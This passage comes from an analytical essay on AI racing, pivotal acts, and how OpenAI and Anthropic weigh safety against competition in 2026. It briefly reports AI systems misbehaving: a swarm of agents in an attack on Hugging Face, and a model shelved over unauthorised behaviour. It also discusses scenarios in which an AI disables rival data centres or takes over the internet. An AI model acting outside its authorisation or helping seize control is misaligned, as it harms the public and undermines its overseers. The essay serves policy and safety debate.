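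Congress has passed none of these proposals. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and Republicans have followed him. Democrats take control of both houses in January and may pass a bill, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Amodei may also have little support from other companies, since Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

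Even a strict American law would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. Judging by the average gap since 2023, that would take them about seven months. Extending a halt to China would take an agreement between the two governments. In September they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Reuters reported that they had also agreed on a dialogue, which Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the hotline nor the dialogue limits what a company in either country may build.

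## Reasons AI companies give for building powerful AI first

The companies building the most powerful AI also warn that it could cause a catastrophe. They usually justify building it by saying that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so it is better for careful people to lead its development. This is a milder version of the argument for pivotal acts, as none of the leading companies has publicly proposed disabling its competitors. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model to behave, calls the company's decision to develop a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet" on this reasoning.

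| Step in the argument for pivotal acts | What the companies' argument does with it |
|---|---|
| An unaligned superhuman AI would probably cause a catastrophe | Weakens it: a catastrophe is possible, and careful work can make it unlikely |
| One developer's safe AI does not protect everyone | Mostly rejects it |
| Other developers will soon catch up | Keeps it |
| Only a powerful AI can stop them in time | Drops it |
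| Nobody else will stop them | Keeps part of it: nobody can stop AI altogether, but laws can shape it |
| Using the AI to stop them is less risky than leaving them alone | Replaces it: building AI is less risky than leaving it to others |

Without the fourth step, the argument needs no force and no single decisive act. It also doesn't explain how the race ends.

The companies have to reject the second step. If a careless developer's AI could kill everybody no matter how careful the leading developer was, the leader would protect nobody unless it also changed what the others did. A pivotal act would do this by force. Amodei instead expects competitors to copy good practices, and he thinks AI from careful companies will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

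### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Altman used the argument before OpenAI existed, in an email to Musk dated 25 May 2015. The email came out in a later court case between the two men and is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that YC, the start-up investor he ran, might begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

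Altman couldn't be expected to make a full argument in a few lines of email, but he doesn't say what Google would do badly or ask whether a second well-funded project would make powerful AI arrive sooner. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model because its scientists feared a German bomb, and Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one.

Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, which Google owned. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes him as saying that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship".

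The same fear soon divided OpenAI's founders. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that the company structure they were negotiating could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that control, but they thought he had shown otherwise in the negotiation. They agreed with him that Hassabis might become a dictator, so they argued it was a bad idea to let Musk become one if he chose. They also admitted they had not thought seriously about what success would mean, because doing so had seemed hubristic. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

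OpenAI partly answered the worry in its 2018 Charter, where it committed to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is nearly the reverse of a pivotal act, since the company that is behind stands down voluntarily. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company that meant this would have an enmity of 0 towards the other project, and the leader could then choose complete safety.

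The promise has weak points, though. OpenAI would decide which projects were safety-conscious and work out the details case by case. The trigger also works only if one project is visibly ahead. When the top models change places every few weeks, two companies may both have a better-than-even chance, and neither has to give way. The Charter also says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, which conflicts with its promise to stand aside.

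OpenAI relied on the promise for some years. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the promise beside a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published in April 2026, left it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before proceeding. This would require less of OpenAI than the Charter did, but it might be more practical, because several companies could pause together without agreeing on who deserved to win.

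Altman also wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposes sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring, whereas supporters of a pivotal act want one trusted holder to have it, at least briefly. Wide sharing avoids a dictator but gives more people the means to cause a disaster. To counter that danger, Altman recommends stronger defences throughout society, such as medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen. These would have to arrive in time, and attackers currently seem furthest ahead in biology.

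### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a more specific reason for building powerful models, which is that safety researchers need them. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. Researchers also have to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them will produce convincing evidence of it.

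Anthropic recognised that its research might speed up the deployment of dangerous systems, but thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the best. It said it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, to avoid accelerating the field. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to customers.

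This argument supports having access to strong models, which doesn't require being first. A company a few months behind could study nearly all the same problems, and so could outside researchers if the leading companies gave them access. The argument also weakens as models improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, researchers have plenty to study without a stronger model, and the need for research is now a reason to wait. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time well.

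### The entente of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) comes closest to proposing a pivotal act of all the companies' published reasoning, though it is mostly about the good AI could do. It proposes that democracies form an "entente" to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by protecting their supply chains, scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. They would use the lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported them. Eventually the remaining adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, in Arena Magazine, calls the essay one of the most sophisticated accounts of what it would mean for AI to go well, and describes its hope of perhaps securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies.

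Like a pivotal act, the entente would use a lead in AI to end the competition. But elected governments would carry it out instead of a company, over years and without destroying any chips. Adversaries could accept or refuse the coalition's offer, but not as equals, because the coalition would also be able to defeat them. The United States made an offer from a similar position in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the Soviet Union refused it.

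The plan depends on the lead lasting. Since 2023, Chinese developers have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, which leaves little time to turn better software into weapons, train armies to use them and assemble a coalition. AI might speed up all of this, but an adversary that expected to face a much stronger opponent would have a reason to sabotage the project or attack while it still could.

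In his essay "The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion", Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues against the plan for a Western coalition to build AGI first. He notes that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He argues that it is against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences, mainly because nobody knows how to control AGI and the coalition would be racing to build something that could defeat it too. He would rather have countries develop AI tools that people can control. His objection fails if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, in which case the arguments about power matter more.

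A writer in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs thought that Amodei had a "shockingly simplistic" picture of good democracies stopping bad autocracies, and that he was helping to hand a terrible power to the American military.

Amodei has since warned, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, that an automated army of drones could help a democratic government entrench itself by obeying unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. In September he told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He suggested joint governance by several elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange. This might address the danger of one government seizing control, but the coalition may not be ready before its lead ends.

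### Why the companies reject a halt

In his September essay, Amodei described Anthropic's position as a middle way. He wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but not building it deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He asked for a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

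His second essay, on 30 November, described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

The first reason depends on the third. If nobody can keep control of a powerful AI, the United States would gain nothing by building it before China. Stefan Bauschard makes this argument in *The Race to What?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and wants democracies to be strong enough to deter attacks. But he thinks Amodei gives too little support for the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to make all of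 those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

Amodei (2026) defends the third reason in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably lead powerful AI to seek power. He thinks this claim treats a vague argument about incentives as proof and wrongly assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. Amodei still considers misalignment a real risk, because models behave unpredictably and some of their odd behaviour could be persistent and destructive. *On The Adolescence of Technology* replies that the single goal is a carefully argued conclusion about very capable AI, not a hidden assumption as Amodei claims. Research on current models can't settle the disagreement, because the pessimists'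 argument is about far more capable systems.

Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He stresses that compliance would be hard to verify, a difficulty that applies to both a halt and a slowdown. Inspectors could enforce a halt by looking for large training runs, but to enforce a slower pace they would also have to judge how capable each model was. However, states would have a stronger reason to cheat on a halt because they would be giving up more. One online commenter asked how anybody knows that America's adversaries would refuse a slowdown if a coalition seriously bargained for one. As far as the public record shows, nobody has tried.

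OpenAI published a statement a few hours after Amodei's second essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) attributes it to Altman and Brockman. OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing science, new businesses, medicine and national security. It accepts competition between companies and between countries, but rejects a race that only one company wins. It wants shared standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind.

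### An argument available to everyone

Altman wanted to build AGI before Google. Musk was afraid of DeepMind, and by July 2023 he was also racing OpenAI. Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that Musk and Altman both believed AI could wipe out humanity and were competing to build a superintelligence that served human interests. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that put safety first. Each decision may have seemed sensible to the people making it, but together they gave Google three new competitors. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five makes a disaster considerably more likely.

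In a LessWrong post, Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety whose members typically say that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group had better build it. Any group can make this argument about itself, so it doesn't help an outsider decide which group to trust. If five companies each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong, and their employees are badly placed to know which, because they know their own colleagues' good intentions but judge competitors by their accidents.

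A company that is the most careful when it joins the race may become less careful, because a leader under competition can take only the precautions it has time for before a rival catches up. The case for joining therefore depends on how careful the company will be with a rival weeks behind, compared with how careful the others would have been without it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing essays by technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he doesn't think Amodei should set the pace of AI development, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's reply, in effect, is that he doesn't want to set it alone, and he has asked for federal law that would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. Anthropic would still have a large influence on the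 rules, because few other organisations understand what they would cover.

### Whether another careful company reduces the risk

Whether joining the race reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how the danger arises. Suppose first that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, with a 30% chance if it is one of the companies already competing and a 10% chance if it is a more careful newcomer. If the newcomer would win 40% of the time, joining would cut the total risk from 30% to 22% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%).

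Suppose the newcomer also makes everyone hurry, raising its own risk to 15% and the others' to 40%. The total risk is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 40%, or 30%, and the benefit is gone. If the newcomer instead persuades the others to copy its precautions, and their risk falls to 20%, the total is 16%.

The result changes if any company's AI could cause the catastrophe, regardless of which company finishes first. The existing companies then have a 30% chance of causing one, and the newcomer has an independent 10% chance. A careful newcomer that leaves the others' risk unchanged therefore raises the total risk from 30% to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. To lower the total, it would have to bring the others' risk below about 22%, a reduction of more than a quarter.

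Amodei objects to picturing AI development as rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the risk. That objection is fair, and the example lets the risks change, but the objection also shows how much his case depends on influencing competitors. His method, which he calls the "Race to the Top," is to show that responsible practices are possible and then use market pressure to spread them. He says it "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster" than others build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

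Some public evidence supports this. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and in November OpenAI gave four organisations narrower access. But OpenAI might have let them in anyway, because the Hugging Face attack had already embarrassed it in July.

Amodei concedes that his method works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. thezvi concludes that Anthropic pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks the better practices don't justify the race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate and because a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that a company in second place can set an example, but says it has less influence.

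Anthropic's history shows how hard it is to stay behind on purpose. One critic claims that its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier and would release only second-best models. Anthropic publicly said it began selling Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In early 2024, Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 at the top of Epoch's index. Nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, but the company no longer trails the leaders in order to study them.

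Researcher Andy Matuschak found *Core views on AI safety* unpersuasive because it barely discussed incentives. He argued that founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that anyone claiming they would resist it should explain themselves at much greater length. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, a question the Race to the Top responds to. The pressure he described has grown since he wrote. WSOC-TV reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest public offering on record, so many more people now have a financial interest in its growth. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission.

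### Whether the public gets a say

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, from Obsolete, makes an objection that would still apply even if Anthropic were as careful as it claims. Amodei says legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, but the piece argues that a democratic process for something this important would begin by deciding whether to build it. Anthropic has asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it gives Claude, but it has not asked whether Claude should exist.

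The companies do invite the public into later decisions. Altman's principles say that people should make key decisions about AI democratically, and OpenAI's November statement leaves society to determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But both companies have already decided that development will continue. Most products are invented without a public vote, but that is a weaker excuse when the makers think their product might kill the people they didn't ask. A developer carrying out a pivotal act would have a worse version of this problem, since it would also be destroying other people's property.

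### The promise to stop

Both companies say there are circumstances in which they would not build the technology. Anthropic's 2023 document describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make a system much more capable than people safe. In that case, the company would gather evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. If making such a system safe were nearly impossible rather than impossible, Anthropic might push for a halt to AI development while researchers worked on the problem. It adds that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should assume it could be in one until it has sufficient evidence otherwise.

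Someone who believes in pivotal acts may draw the opposite lesson from the same evidence, because the harder alignment looks, the more dangerous everyone else's AI seems. Anthropic's response is safer, since its own system would be dangerous for the same reason as everyone else's. But that response relies on the world's institutions to stop everybody, which Amodei now calls infeasible. He may think that stronger evidence would change what is feasible. In June he wrote that the most powerful systems might become like weaponisable nuclear materials, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than the testing he was proposing.

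In November he repeated that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". A few hours later OpenAI said it would rather go without superintelligence than have people lose control of their future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. Neither essay says what the company would do next if its competitors carried on. OpenAI proposes basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which an outsider could test. For now, each company would have to decide whether to stop work on its own product while its nearest competitor was perhaps a few months behind.

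## What companies have done when safety and competition pulled apart

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written down how a competitor's conduct can change their own safety requirements. In 2026 both also delayed or restricted models while rivals were close behind, so people can now compare those written rules with what the companies did.

### OpenAI's rule about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI that could cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model with "High" dangerous abilities. If the abilities are "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

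A section on marginal risk deals with a rival that develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that this could raise the danger to the whole world and limit how much its own safeguards can help. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its requirements for that kind of ability, but only on these conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
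- It tells the public about the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares evidence for this.

Fortune (2025) reported that criticism centred on a line in OpenAI's announcement saying the company "may adjust our requirements". The next sentence of the announcement set out the conditions for any adjustment.

The reasoning behind the clause works best for misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents little by refusing. The reasoning works badly for a system that might turn on its makers, because a second unaligned AI adds to the danger from the first. Suppose a rival's system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI relaxes its safeguards so that the independent risk from its own system rises from 5% to 20%. OpenAI would still be more careful than the rival, but the total risk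 would rise from about 34% to 44%. The first condition ought to forbid this, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

The clause may also be hard to use honestly. In November OpenAI said it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position can hardly confirm that a rival's safeguards are worse, at least until the rival's model is on sale and others can test it. A rival's releases can also influence OpenAI less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other things. The framework doesn't require a public announcement when this factor changes an ordinary decision.

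### Anthropic's earlier promise to pause

Anthropic's old policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One defender of the change pointed out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might abandon key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

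Anthropic's main reason for changing the rule was that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was acting on what it expected competitors to do.

In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result, and stronger models are out by the time such trials end. Some protections might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest security standard it defines "currently not possible". The company could have defined its future requirements so loosely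 that it would always meet them, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

Those difficulties are real, but the ambiguity was already affecting decisions when the promise was dropped. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

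The new policy's promises are narrower and depend on where competitors stand. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
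| It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions as far as it can tell, and delay until it can |
| It has "strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

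The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in that situation, which is the starting point of the argument for pivotal acts. The situation may also be near. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which resembles the definition of a highly capable model, although METR used a later baseline and looked at well-specified tasks.

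An April update to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. Anthropic can therefore do everything it once promised, but not doing so would no longer break the policy. The July edition (2026, version 3.4) still lists the appendix on competitors.

### The pauses and restricted releases of 2026

Even so, both companies held models back during the year.

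| When in 2026 | Decision | Length | Reason or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public | About four months | Anthropic called it too dangerous for general release |
| August | OpenAI pauses training aimed at deployment | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first | Wider access to follow within days, without the full hacking abilities | First OpenAI model rated Critical for hacking |
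| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not given in its November statement | Safety and security work |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release dropped | Unauthorised behaviour |
| November to January | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

The restriction on Mythos lasted the longest. According to Tech Trenches, a blog by a programmer who is sceptical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. An unauthorised group still gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

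In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. Axios reported the two-week pause on 18 August, and OpenAI later said it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Reuters had reported earlier that month that the company was also stopping internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. When Astra came out, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios.

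OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Its rival Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier.

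The best documented case is Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. Pretraining was due to start in November. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the main purpose is to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He says no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

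Anthropic is using the delay to work on safety and security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

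### What the delays cost

The law did not require either company to do most of this. Executives who cared only about winning would have had little reason to announce a delay to their next model, and OpenAI's researchers could evidently stop a release by objecting. One reader of the LessWrong post argued that Anthropic's step "isn't just a delay", because moving researchers off capability work is a sacrifice too.

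The losses from a delay are hard to measure. If a rival is four months behind, a six-week delay could shrink the gap to about two and a half months. But Exame (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic is continuing, and chips reserved for the big run can do other work in the meantime, so the company may make up some of the six weeks later. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it can still use the model in its own research, and competitors can't copy the model's outputs. Anthropic's real lead may therefore have shrunk less than its public one while Mythos was off the market. However, Amodei says the delays also affected models Anthropic wanted to use internally, according to Scripps News.

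Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic meanwhile released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. The blog argues that the company postponed a training run that outsiders can't see, while everything it could sell that quarter arrived on schedule. This is a fair description of November, when the postponement didn't affect customers, although the pause on general releases may affect them later.

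Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WSOC-TV reports, but the rise isn't clear evidence that investors expected the delay to cost the company little. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy the stock. Investors may also have been reacting to another part of the essay. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei described replacing outside software with programs that Claude helped to write.

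### Who can check the dates

Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original November date and the new one. This is Tech Trenches' main complaint, and it adds that Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough to start.

The company's share prospectus gives some independent evidence of the delay. Tech Trenches reports that the filing, made public on 26 October, already listed the delay among the risks to investors. In it, Anthropic said it had recently postponed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. A company can face legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing also shows that the company regarded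 safety work as a commercial cost before it publicly presented the delay as a matter of principle, though both can be true. The passage, as the blog reports it, mentions theft but not alignment, which Amodei gave equal weight five weeks later.

The blog also notes that Anthropic's warnings about AI have tended to come close to product launches and fundraising, though its writer admits to having no proof that the timing was deliberate. Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that some warnings are likely to fall near one of these events by chance.

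Anthropic is also trying out a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Using a new model to find better ways to train AI could plausibly count as either kind of research, and for now the company decides which it is. In the same essay, Amodei warned against relying on big technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution" as part of his case for legislation, and that warning applies to Anthropic's rule as well.

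An outside group such as METR could do the checking. In October Anthropic reported that it had brought in six METR staff and given them equipment, desks and access to internal systems. According to Exame, that access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. None of these exceptions obviously covers the start date of a training run or a log of which jobs used a new model. If METR confirmed the date and the log, the main objection to the November announcement would disappear, but it would be much harder to check whether a delay was long enough.

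OpenAI's pauses have the same weakness, since outsiders know their length and scope mainly from OpenAI. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is somewhat better supported, because the Wall Street Journal reported it. But outsiders can't count the times staff raised a concern and lost the argument, so the record shows that safety sometimes took priority but not how often.

thezvi, who has followed Anthropic closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't. He also finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of how the company would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely, which is the point at which it has promised to stop. Six weeks of extra work doesn't answer that question, because Anthropic chose the delay while still believing that it could succeed.

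### Whether the same restraint would hold for a decisive system

No company has claimed to be planning a pivotal act or to have a system that could carry one out. The 2026 decisions were about commercial models. Restricted releases, for example, are hardly relevant to pivotal acts because the developer keeps full access to its own system. The pauses in training and internal work are more relevant.

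OpenAI's decision to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra despite the competition is probably the most encouraging case. The company reported unauthorised behaviour, a fault that would be especially dangerous in a system told to disable ten data centres and touch nothing else. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it gave up an improvement rather than its place in the market.

A developer with a decisive system would have much more to lose by waiting. Its leaders might believe that a careless rival would kill everyone, whereas a company that paused in 2026 probably risked losing money and a few weeks of lead. They would also need to wait longer. The checks in the earlier example took twelve months, while the longest delay of 2026 lasted about four months and the latest is planned to last at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leads are so short.

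At the same point, Anthropic's written policy would stop requiring the company to wait. If its leaders considered a rival four months behind to be arriving "soon", the promise to delay would never apply. Otherwise, it would apply at first and lapse as the rival caught up, with perhaps eight months of checks still to do. Even then, the policy would not call for using the system against anyone.

OpenAI's clause would be a slightly bigger obstacle. A developer planning a pivotal act would probably believe its system was safer than its rivals' and that using it would lower overall risk, so it could persuade itself that it met two of the clause's conditions. To meet the third, it would have to announce in advance that it was relaxing its safeguards, which would alert the companies it meant to stop.
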